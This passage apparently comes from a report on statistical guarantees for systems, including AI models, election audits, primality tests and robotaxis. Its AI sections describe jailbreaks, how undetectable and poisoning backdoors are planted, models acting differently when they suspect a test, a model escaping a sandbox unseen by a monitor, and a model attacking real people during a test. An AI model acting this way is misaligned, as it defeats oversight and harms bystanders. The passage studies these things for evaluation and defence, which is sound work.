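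One of Feng and colleagues' settings has 100 human-labelled answers, 10,000 judged answers and a failure limit of 25%. If the judge flags 90% of bad answers and 5% of good ones, their formula passes a system at 95% confidence when its estimated failure rate is about 20% or lower. With the 100 human labels alone, the estimate would have to be about 18% or lower. If the developers knew the judge's error rates exactly, they could accept an estimate of up to 24%. Feng and colleagues call the loss from not knowing these rates the "Oracle Gap".

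The saving disappears at strict limits. With ε at 0.1%, the judge flags 5.085% of answers from a system exactly at the limit and 5% from a perfect one. To tell these apart, the developers must know the judge's false-alarm rate extremely precisely. By the same formula, they would need about 178,000 human-labelled answers to give a perfect system even a 50% chance of passing. Under the zero-failure rule, people would need to read only 2,995 answers. An AI judge with this many false alarms is therefore nearly useless for certifying that failures are rare, although it can help when the limit is loose.

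If an AI writes the tests, the guarantee also depends on how it generates them. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) suggests using an AI agent to generate requirements for a model to meet. If the generator is fixed and each draw is independent, the usual bounds hold, but only for the mix of requirements that this generator produces. A generator that adapts to the model's earlier answers may find more faults, but its tests no longer meet these sampling assumptions. Developers can use adaptive tests to find and fix faults, then measure the failure rate on a separate random sample.

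### Attackers and undetectable backdoors

Methods that correct for drift fail against an attacker. If an input that causes a failure makes up one in a trillion ordinary requests, an attacker who sends only that input increases its frequency a trillionfold. No useful bound over nearby distributions covers so large a change.

Attackers do find such inputs. According to the UK government's December 2025 *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, could bypass the safeguards of every system they tested. The time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. That time measures how much work an attack takes, which is more relevant here than a failure rate,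 but it doesn't limit what a more patient attacker could do.

A hostile developer can make the problem much worse. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on held-out applications and finds it accurate. But the company has hidden a mechanism in it that approves any loan after a tiny change to the application, such as different final digits in the amount requested. The company can then sell these changes to applicants.

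Their first construction works on any classifier and relies on digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key, which produces signatures, and a public key, which checks them. Without the secret key, nobody can produce a valid signature in a feasible amount of time. The company proceeds as follows:

1. It trains an honest classifier.
2. It adds a check that reads certain small details of each input as a signature on the rest of the input.
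3. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer that the company wants. Otherwise it gives the honest answer.

The bank can choose any tests it likes and can use earlier answers to choose later ones. But it would have to produce a valid signature without the key to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the honest one. Any efficient test that found the backdoor could therefore be used to forge signatures efficiently, which cryptographers have strong reasons to think is impossible. Even applicants who have bought altered applications can't use them to make new ones.

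Valid signatures practically never occur by chance, so a statistical guarantee for this classifier would be true but wouldn't protect the bank. No number of tests, and no statistical correction to their results, can change that.

The theorem above concerns black-box testing, in which the bank sees only inputs and outputs. Someone who could read the classifier's code might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give a second construction for two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. In this construction, the company follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can detect the backdoor efficiently, even with all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether this extends to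 other popular training methods.

The defences the paper considers all act on the model or its training instead of looking for the backdoor. The company could prove that it ran an agreed training procedure with truly random numbers. Such a proof takes far more computing than the training, and it doesn't help a bank that is paying for the company's expertise in designing the procedure. The bank could train the classifier a little further, but the signature backdoor can survive that. It could add random noise to each input, as smoothed classifiers do, but it would have to know how large the hidden changes are, and enough noise may also ruin the classifier's answers on unaltered inputs.

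A newer proposal, *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026), lets the company attach a certificate that its model is as valid as an honestly trained one on the user's data distribution. This would help against careless or dishonest training, but a model can meet that standard and still contain a backdoor, because the inputs that trigger it almost never occur in the user's data.

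Most of the backdoors researchers have planted in language models are less secure than this. The attacker typically adds falsely labelled examples to the training data, and the model learns to misbehave when the input contains a trigger. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such a trigger can't be both easy to install and hard to reconstruct. A defender with the model's weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used can recover the trigger rule by running the same training.

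Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together as the number of examples increased, but neither learned anything when it was a cryptographically hard pattern. A defender still needs a source of examples. They might come from an investigation after an attack or from testers who happen on the trigger, but an attacker can make both unlikely by using the trigger rarely.

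### Models that suspect a test

An AI model can also treat tests and real use differently even if nobody has planted a trigger. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported the institute's findings from pre-release tests of AI models. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem.

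The 96% figure shows that Mythos 5.2 rarely mistook the test for ordinary use. It doesn't show whether suspecting a test changed the model's behavior, or how often the model suspects one when it is working for real users. Both affect how well the measured failure rate predicts the rate in real use. Suppose a model fails in 5% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the measured failure rate is 0.2%. If it suspects one in 10% of real cases, the failure rate in use is 4.5%. A model that behaves the same either way could also suspect a test in 96% of test runs, but its suspicion would not create a difference between the two failure rates.

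In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic audited its models using tools that read their internal states. A judge model linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice by the audited model in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and in 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the measured failure rates for this effect.

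Other studies differ on the size of the effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers changed how often a model acted covertly by adding remarks about being tested to its reasoning or removing them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on the models' behavior.

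*EvalDetectBench* (2026), a set of tests for this kind of awareness, notes that a model may also misbehave because it believes a simulation has no consequences. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A model that makes this mistake can do real harm. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thought nothing was real.

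Evaluators could count only the runs in which the model didn't suspect a test. If 4% of runs qualify, collecting 2,995 of them takes about 75,000 runs. But evaluators usually detect suspicion from the model's remarks, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. The Beam developers use such remarks only as a warning sign. They compared how often the remarks appear in safety tests and in live traffic, and found similar rates except in tests of jailbreak resistance.

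Models are less likely to recognise a realistic test. In OpenAI's replayed conversations, they suspected a test about as often as in real traffic, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. Realistic tests are harder to build for an agent that uses tools over many steps, because evaluators have to simulate the files, websites and programs convincingly. Ordinary traffic also contains few opportunities for a catastrophic act, and if evaluators add some, they risk making the test recognisable again.

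Monitoring a model in use avoids the need to predict its behaviour from tests, but a monitor's measured success with one model may be a poor guide to its success with the next. AISI had models try to break out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, against less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. But AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

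Researchers with access to a model's internals can also use them to study how it behaves in real use. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes work by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. According to *A Model Organism*, the effects of such adjustments in other studies have varied in size and direction from model to model. Srivastava considers a probe that reads from the internals whether a hidden trigger is active. If the probe is right 90% of the time, both when the trigger is active and when it isn't, his formula gives about 1.5 million samples as enough to estimate the failure rate in use to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. Estimating it to within a tenth of a point takes a hundred times as many.

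If a model recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, statistical analysis of the results can't show how it would behave in real use. The formal reason, given in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), is that test results can't favour either of two hypotheses about a model if both predict the same results in every available test. Nobody has shown that a current model recognises tests this reliably, but according to *A Calibrated Instrument*, one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

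## Checks that supply their own randomness: primality tests, election audits and smoothed classifiers

Someone who can predict or recognise the tests can prepare a system to pass them. In a few applications, the checker can prevent this by drawing random numbers for the check only after the object to be checked is final. The guarantee then depends on those numbers, whatever inputs users or attackers send. People already accept such guarantees in cryptography and elections when a proof would be slow or unavailable.

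### Testing whether a number is prime

Encryption software often needs prime numbers hundreds of digits long. If it uses a composite number (one with smaller factors) by mistake, an attacker may be able to break the encryption. Nobody can try every possible factor of such a large number, so software usually runs the Miller-Rabin test, which looks for signs that the number is composite.

The test uses two facts about a prime n. First, when any whole number from 1 to n − 1 (the base) is raised to the power n − 1 and divided by n, the remainder is 1. Second, 1 and n − 1 are the only numbers in that range whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n.

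To test 65, the checker picks a base and squares it six times to reach the 64th power, keeping only the remainder after division by 65 at each step. If 65 were prime, the remainders would either all be 1 or reach 64 and then be 1 from the next step on. With base 2 they are 2, 4, 16, 61, 16, 61 and 16, so 65 is composite. With base 8 they are 8, 64, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which a prime could also produce. Six of the 64 possible bases give results consistent with a prime, so a random base has about a 9% chance of missing that 65 is composite. When n − 1 is not a power of 2, the test starts from an odd power of the base and squares from there.

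Michael Rabin proved in 1980 that no composite number passes the Miller–Rabin primality test with more than a quarter of the possible bases. If the checker draws 40 bases independently at random, the chance that a composite number passes with all 40 is at most (1/4)^40 = 2^−80, or about one in 10^24. This bound is δ, the chance of a wrong result. The test can be wrong only when it reports a prime, because a single failure proves that the number is composite.

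Ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion takes billions of failure-free tests. Forty rounds are enough here because a composite number fails each round with a probability of at least three-quarters, while a prime never fails. This bound holds for every composite number, so it doesn't matter who supplied the number.

Most composite numbers are much easier to catch than the worst case. According to *Average Case Error Estimates of the Strong Lucas Test* (2023), if a randomly chosen odd 500-bit number passes a single round, the chance that it is composite is very small. Software that generates its own candidates therefore needs few rounds. But in some protocols, such as Diffie-Hellman key exchange, an attacker may choose the number and, according to *From Worst to Average Case to Incremental Search Bounds* (2024), could construct a composite that passes unusually often. The checker can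 then rely only on the worst-case limit, a one-in-four chance of passing each round.

That limit also holds only if the attacker can't predict the bases. A program that always used bases 8 and 18 would accept 65 as prime, however often it repeated the test. Attackers can defeat longer fixed lists too. In 1995, François Arnault published a way to construct composites that pass the Miller-Rabin test for several chosen bases. *Ours go to 211* (2026) presents composites that pass the weaker Euler test for 47 prime bases.

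Gary Miller's original 1976 version of the test uses no random numbers. Its correctness relies on the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, and it may have to try every base up to 2(ln n)², which is about 3.8 million bases for a 2,000-bit number. Testing 40 random bases takes roughly a hundred-thousandth of that work.

### Errors in the hardware

A hardware fault is more likely to cause a wrong answer than an event with probability 2^−80. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) used Google's records of memory errors to estimate that any one bit flips with a probability of about 10^−19 per second. They showed that a single flipped bit in a program could make it report every odd number as prime. If the program stays in memory for a month, the chance of that flip is about 2.6 × 10^−13, or 300 billion times 2^−80.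 After 21 rounds, the hardware is the main source of error, so the other 19 add little protection.

Memory that detects or corrects errors removes most of this risk. A single parity bit reveals one flipped bit but not two. If the memory has one and is checked ten times a second, the chance falls to about 2^−108 after a month. Stronger error correction makes it negligible.

A proof that runs on the same computer is also vulnerable to hardware faults. The program in Gunn and colleagues' example divides by every possible factor and uses no random numbers, so it would always be right on perfect hardware. On ordinary hardware, replacing 40 random rounds with such a program would not make the answer more reliable.

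### Auditing an election

Many places count paper ballots with machines, and a bug or an attack could make the machines report the wrong winner. Even a proof that the counting software is correct wouldn't show that the machines ran that software on election day. A risk-limiting audit avoids the problem by checking the reported winner against a random sample of the paper ballots. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong winner, whatever caused the mistake, so it corresponds to δ.

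Suppose the machines report 55% for candidate A and 45% for candidate B, a margin of 10 percentage points, and the risk limit is 5%. In one common method, officials keep a score that starts at 1:

1. They draw a ballot at random and read it by hand.
2. They multiply the score by 0.55/0.5 = 1.1 if the vote is for A, or by 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 if it is for B.
3. They confirm the result once the score reaches 1/0.05 = 20. Until then, they keep drawing. If the score stays too low, they count every ballot by hand, and that count decides the winner.

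After 600 ballots with 330 votes for A and 270 for B, the score is 1.1^330 × 0.9^270, or about 20.2, and the audit ends. If the machine count is right, the audit checks about 600 ballots on average, even when millions of people voted.

If A really tied or lost, at most half the ballots are for A, so the score doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, by the same reasoning we used for the robot's chance of falling off the ledge.

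Close elections need much larger samples. At the same risk limit, an audit examines about 150 ballots on average when the margin is 20 points, but about 60,000 when it is one point. Georgia's first statewide audit covered the 2020 presidential election, which had a margin of about 0.2 points. A sample would have needed about a million ballots, so officials counted all five million by hand and confirmed the winner.

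If the machines keep a record of how they read each ballot, officials can compare those records with the paper, which takes far fewer ballots. One misread ballot can shift the margin by at most two votes, so a reported 10-point margin can hide a wrong winner only if the machines misread at least 5% of the ballots. By the zero-failure rule, an audit that finds no discrepancies in 59 random ballots meets a 5% risk limit.

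Colorado has used risk-limiting audits statewide since 2017, and laws in Georgia, Rhode Island and Virginia also require them. In Colorado, counties first submit lists of their stored ballots. Officials then roll ten-sided dice in public and use the digits to select the sample, so nobody can know beforehand which ballots will be checked. But the risk limit covers only errors in counting the stored paper. If someone swaps or removes ballots before the draw, a random sample can still confirm the wrong winner.

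### Classifiers with added noise

An attacker can often change a classifier's answer by altering an image too slightly for people to notice. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used random noise to rule out such changes up to a certain size. Their "smoothed" classifier gives the answer that an ordinary classifier would most often give for noisy copies of the image. The noise in each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

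Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

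Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common answer.
2. Classify another 100,000 noisy copies and count how many get that answer.
3. Use the Clopper-Pearson method to find a lower limit on p_A. The runner-up's probability is at most 1 − p_A, so the formula simplifies to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).
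4. If the lower limit is one half or less, issue no certificate.

They set δ, which they call α, at 0.001. If σ is 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the same answer, the lower limit on p_A is about 98.9% and R is about 1.14.

The formula holds for any classifier. Cohen and colleagues proved this by finding the classifier that is easiest to fool for a given p_A and showing that even its answer stays the same within R. RoMA also relies on a normal curve, but it assumes that the network's scores follow one. In smoothing, the curve describes noise that the checker generates, so its shape is known.

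An attacker could still submit many images in the hope of getting a wrong certificate. At δ = 0.001, a million images could produce about a thousand wrong certificates. A much lower δ would reduce this risk and shrink the certified radius only slightly. If all 100,000 copies get the same answer, reducing δ from one in a thousand to one in a billion shrinks the radius from 3.8σ to 3.5σ.

Cohen and colleagues' classifiers correctly classified 49% of test images from ImageNet with a certified radius of at least 0.5. The share fell to 37% at a radius of 1 and 12% at a radius of 3. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

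### Smoothing since 2019

More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to classify, so no single noise level suits every image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed model to choose the noise level for each image. The two models' chances of error add up, so each model gets half of δ. The paper reports gains on ImageNet of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. In tests on CIFAR-10, a set of smaller images, the method needed about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

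Other researchers want to avoid sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes certification almost ten times faster by calculating the effect of noise on a simplified, locally linear version of the network. However, the result then depends on how well the simplified version matches the real network, which was not a concern with the original method.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build networks whose outputs provably can't change by more than their inputs do, so their certificates have no failure probability δ. Their best network, with 2 billion parameters, gives a correct, certified answer for 22.4% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1. That is up from 14.2% for an earlier network of this kind, but well below the 37% that smoothing reached in 2019. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson consider smoothing unsuitable where guarantees must be absolute,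 and object that it runs the network thousands of times per image. A smaller δ largely answers the first objection in practice, but the repeated runs are harder to avoid.

Researchers are also trying smoothing outside image recognition. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies it to a language model that detects attacks on computer networks, with 200 noisy samples per input. The researchers tested the smoothed model with attacks built against a different model, and it withstood more of them than its certificates required. This result is consistent with a valid guarantee but can't confirm one, because a stronger attack might succeed more often.

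All these certificates cover only small changes. A radius of 1 covers turning one pixel from black to white, or changing 1,000 pixels by about 3% of their range each. A sticker that covers 1% of a typical ImageNet picture and changes every colour value there by half its range would require a radius of about 19. A certificate also shows only that the classifier's answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can be certified.

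The checker also needs a trustworthy source of random numbers. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) altered one bit in every 64 in a widely used random number generator. The change made smoothing misstate a classifier's robustness by a factor of up to 81, yet the generator still passed the randomness tests suggested by NIST, the US standards agency. A checker who lets the developer supply the random numbers therefore can't rely on the certificate, even if the numbers pass those tests.

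### Whether such evidence can replace a proof

Mathematicians use the Miller-Rabin test but don't count a successful run as a proof. The philosopher Don Fallis argued in 1997 that they have no good reason related to gaining knowledge for this. *What Do Mathematicians Want?* (Fallis, 2002) developed the argument further. In a mailing-list post, *more on probabilistic proofs*, he was inclined to think that results confirmed this way ought to appear in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal.

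Fallis points out that mathematicians accept proofs that are less certain than a good random test. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a major result in algebra, is about 10,000 pages long. No one person has followed all of it, and it almost certainly contains errors. Mathematicians also accept incomplete proofs. When Gödel published his second incompleteness theorem, he only outlined part of the argument, and a full proof didn't appear until decades later.

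The philosopher Kenny Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, accepts these points but identifies another difference. The steps of an ordinary proof can convince an expert who doesn't trust the author, a property Easwaran calls "transferability". Suppose an author claims that 65 is prime because it passes the test with bases 8, 18, 47 and 57. Readers can confirm every calculation, but they can't tell from the text whether the author drew those bases at random or picked them because they work. A fixed public list of bases, such as one taken from the digits of π, wouldn't fully solve the problem, because an author who can choose the number could search for a composite number that passes with that list.

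In *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, Jackson (2009) replies that readers can draw their own bases. He compares this to filling in the missing steps of a proof sketch, which different readers may do in different ways. Easwaran had anticipated this suggestion, and says that readers who do this produce new evidence instead of following the author's argument, much as scientists do when they repeat an experiment. He leaves open whether mathematicians should accept such evidence. In *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, Fallis concedes a gap in his earlier work, which considered only what proofs do for individual mathematicians.

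In *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, Hamami gives a separate reason to reject such evidence. If someone could know from 40 random bases that a number is prime, they could deduce that any other base would also pass. Hamami compares this to claiming to know, before the draw, that a lottery ticket will lose. Most philosophers deny that anyone can know this from the odds alone. But regulators mainly have to decide which risks to accept, and they can accept a risk of 2^−80 without settling whether the test provides knowledge.

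Easwaran's point matters more to them. A regulator can check a formal proof without trusting the company that supplied it, but may not be able to tell from a company's report of 2,995 failure-free tests how the company chose them. The company might have left out cases it knew the system would fail, or repeated the whole test until the system passed and reported only that attempt.

A regulator can guard against this by drawing the tests or by repeating them, as Jackson suggests. Repeating a primality test takes moments, but repeating a trial of a medical device or a driverless car could take months. In those cases, the regulator or an independent auditor needs to control the draw from the beginning.

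### What the checker needs

The checker's randomness protects against an opponent only if the object being checked is fixed before the random numbers are drawn. An AI developer could commit to a model by publishing its cryptographic hash, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. The random numbers must also be fresh, and secret until the object is fixed. A regulator could meet both requirements for a language model at little cost.

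It is much harder to ensure that each random sample has a good chance of revealing a problem, and that the error bound holds for the worst object an opponent could supply. Rabin's theorem does this for composite numbers. In an election, the reported margin determines the minimum number of errors needed to change the winner. The backdoored loan classifier has no such minimum, because random inputs practically never contain its trigger. Smoothing provides a worst-case bound by changing how the classifier reaches its answer, but the bound covers only small changes to one input at a time. Nobody has shown that a chatbot capable of giving dangerous instructions must give them in response to some minimum share of randomly chosen requests.

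## What other evidence can add to testing: the example of driverless cars

Developers of driverless cars can't draw a random sample of future traffic the way an auditor draws ballots, so they count the miles their cars drive and the crashes they have. Robotaxis have now driven enough miles to settle some questions about safety, but not yet whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

### How many miles without a death

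In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, asked how far driverless cars must travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. The US rate they used was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With that rate as the limit ε, the zero-failure rule at 95% confidence gives

ln(1/0.05) / (1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. That is far less than the test times for aircraft software, and a large commercial fleet is much faster. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was driving more than 4 million miles a week by June 2026, according to Waymo (2026). At that rate, 275 million miles take 16 months. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

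The figure of 275 million assumes that nobody dies. If there are fatal crashes, the upper limit is the rate at which so few would happen only 5% of the time. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, gives a factor for each number of crashes. Dividing the factor by the miles driven gives the limit:

| Fatal crashes | Poisson factor | Miles needed to show a rate of at most 1.09 per 100 million | Upper limit after 271.3 million miles |
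|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million | 1.10 per 100 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million | 1.75 per 100 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million | 2.32 per 100 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million | 2.86 per 100 million |

In June 2026, Waymo would have been just short of the RAND target even if its cars had never had a fatal crash, and they have had at least two.

### The record on injuries

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so they take fewer miles to measure. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault. The counts below follow from its published percentages. The intervals treat the human rate as exactly known:

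| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo chose the method and supplied the mileage, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in July 2026, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used the crash reports that driverless car companies must file with the US road safety regulator, which include minor scrapes that ordinary drivers would not usually report. The researchers therefore kept only the crashes for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police, along with the doubtful cases.

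That left 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The rate was 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers on the same kinds of road, a reduction of 68% (interval 60% to 75%). The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower (interval 68% to 89%). The study still used Waymo's own mileage figures, because no other source exists. Waymo's competitors don't publish theirs, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates.

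The reduction varied by city: 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate, by 3% in the paper and 4% in IIHS's press release, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). But the Austin figure is based on two crashes in just over half a million miles, so the true rate could be anywhere from about one-eighth to nearly four times the human rate. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had.

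Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* helps explain the low rates. It reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. In only one crash, a moving Waymo hit someone and could plausibly share the blame. It struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

On the streets where Waymo operates, its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than average human drivers. Two different methods give this result, and the gap is too large to be explained by chance.

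### The record on deaths

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, counts two fatal crashes in Waymo's first 127 million miles and says Waymo was not directly responsible for either. One was a seven-car crash in San Francisco, and the other happened in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. According to Waymo's report to the regulator, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the car in Tempe was slowing to turn into a car park and giving way to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit it from behind. The motorcyclist fell into the path of another car and died in hospital.

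Both crashes belong in the count, because the human death rate also includes crashes that someone else caused. Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths, but its data to June 2026 include three crashes with serious injury or death. At most three crashes were therefore fatal, unless there was another for which Waymo couldn't obtain a police report. The upper limit on its rate is 2.3 per 100 million miles with two fatal crashes, or 2.9 with three. Both limits are more than twice the rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

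That rate counts deaths on all US roads, including motorways, while the Waymo figure counts cars involved in fatal crashes on city streets, so the two are not directly comparable. If two cars collide and one person dies, the first measure counts one death and the second counts two cars. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. Excluding motorways, Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in Waymo's cities, or 2.2 per 100 million miles.

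At that rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars were equally dangerous, they would have a 6% chance of two or fewer fatal crashes over that distance and a 15% chance of three or fewer. The record therefore suggests a lower death rate but narrowly fails the usual 5% standard. If the right count is two, Waymo would meet that standard at about 286 million miles, which it would reach within a month or so. If the right count is three, it would need about 350 million miles.

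Each further death changes the target again. In August 2026, CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* reported such a death in Dallas, which Waymo's published comparison does not cover.

The point estimate is just as unstable. Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that two fatal crashes in 127 million miles meant a higher death rate than the American average of one death per about 80 million miles. By June 2026, the same two crashes would have meant one per 136 million miles, better than average. Neither number proved much, because the 95% interval after 127 million miles ran from 0.2 to 5.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

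Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven enough to draw a conclusion about deaths alone. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, estimates that a clear comparison would take around 2 billion miles.

Even if Waymo has 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, it may not have far fewer deaths. Among human drivers in these cities, roughly one in ten crashes with serious injury or death is fatal. Waymo has had three such crashes, and at least two were fatal if the three include both known fatal crashes. If each crash had a one-in-ten chance of being fatal, this would happen only about 3% of the time. It may be bad luck, or Waymo may be better at avoiding the crashes that injure people than those that kill them, such as a speeding driver hitting stationary traffic. Three crashes are too few to show which explanation is right.

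### Which human drivers to compare with

The estimated benefit depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo expects human drivers to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo raises the police crash count to allow for the third of injury crashes that drivers never report, and it gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars mostly drive. IIHS makes neither adjustment and covers the whole urban area.

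Waymo's injury rate is lower than that of human drivers even in a comparison deliberately biased against Waymo. Across all cities, its rate is 0.67 per million miles, including minor injuries that no human driver would have reported. The IIHS rate for human drivers, with no allowance for unreported crashes, is 1.49. Waymo's rate is 55% lower on these figures, but the exact percentage depends on how unreported crashes are treated.

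The average driver is also a low standard, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". Sober, attentive drivers would be a higher standard, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

Many robotaxis drive with nobody inside, which lowers the injury count even if they drive no better than humans. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample, 31 were empty, and 25 of those 31 were in crashes that caused only property damage. A Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, so the airbag figures are a useful check, and they show a similar reduction.

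Waymo's comparison leaves out some harm because it excludes motorways and crashes in which nothing touches its car. Both exclusions apply to a crash near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025. A routing error sent a Waymo onto a motorway it wasn't qualified to use, and it stopped in a traffic lane. Understanding AI reports that an SUV trying to pass the Waymo hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

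### New software and new cities

A mileage total is evidence about one system only if the system stays the same. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases and argues that dividing them would leave too few in each group. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, since a faulty one could make the cars dangerous overnight.

Updates and recalls are frequent enough for this to matter. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. Six months later, it recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

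At 4 million miles a week, restarting the mileage count for each release would cause little delay in testing for serious injuries. Human drivers have a crash with serious injury or death about once in 4.7 million miles, so 14 million miles without one, or three and a half weeks of driving, would show at 95% confidence that a release is no worse than human drivers. For deaths alone, the same test takes about 136 million miles on the local benchmark, or eight months without a fatal crash, and few releases last that long.

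New cities raise the same difficulty. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta with no crash that caused serious injury or death. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about two such crashes, with a 15% chance of having none. The record does show fewer injury crashes there, about 7 compared with the 55 expected of human drivers. So far Waymo has kept its advantage as it has expanded to new cities, but none of the five areas in its comparison has much snow.

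### Combining miles with other evidence

Besides a car's mileage, developers have evidence from simulations, track tests and analyses of what could go wrong. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software replacing a human driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver.

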